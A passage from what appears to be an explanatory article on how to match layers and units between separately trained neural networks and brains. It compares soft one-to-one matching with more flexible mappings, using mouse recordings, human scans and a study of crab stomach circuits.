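This method predicted the other network's activations about as well as a far more flexible seven-layer network did, and it was better at telling layers apart. A soft version of one-to-one matching was the least accurate, and it gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4.

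Soft matching also made the worst predictions for 31 mice and for human brain scans. The mouse recordings covered only some of the neurons, so a neuron's best partner might not have been recorded, and each point in a human scan averages over many neurons. These problems don't affect the artificial networks, so the result for those networks is the strongest evidence against strict matching. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that stricter mappings separated families of vision models better. The two studies set different tasks, since Thobani and colleagues also required a mapping to recognise the same layer in networks that differed only in their seeds.

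This approach avoids the question of ancestry and gives researchers a baseline, because two networks shouldn't have to match more closely than two individuals of the same kind do. But researchers still have to decide which networks belong to one kind, and a good mapping between layers doesn't show which individual units correspond. Thobani and colleagues also doubt that changing the random seed produces the kind of variation found among real brains.

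Even individuals of one species may not share the details of a circuit. As evidence, Trott cites a 2004 study by Prinz and colleagues, who simulated many versions of a small circuit that controls rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Very different combinations of connection strengths and cell properties produced almost the same activity. The researchers knew which neurons corresponded across versions, so the differences in connection strength were no reason to doubt the match. Two separately trained networks could likewise have corresponding circuits with quite different weights, and a test based on connections should allow for that.
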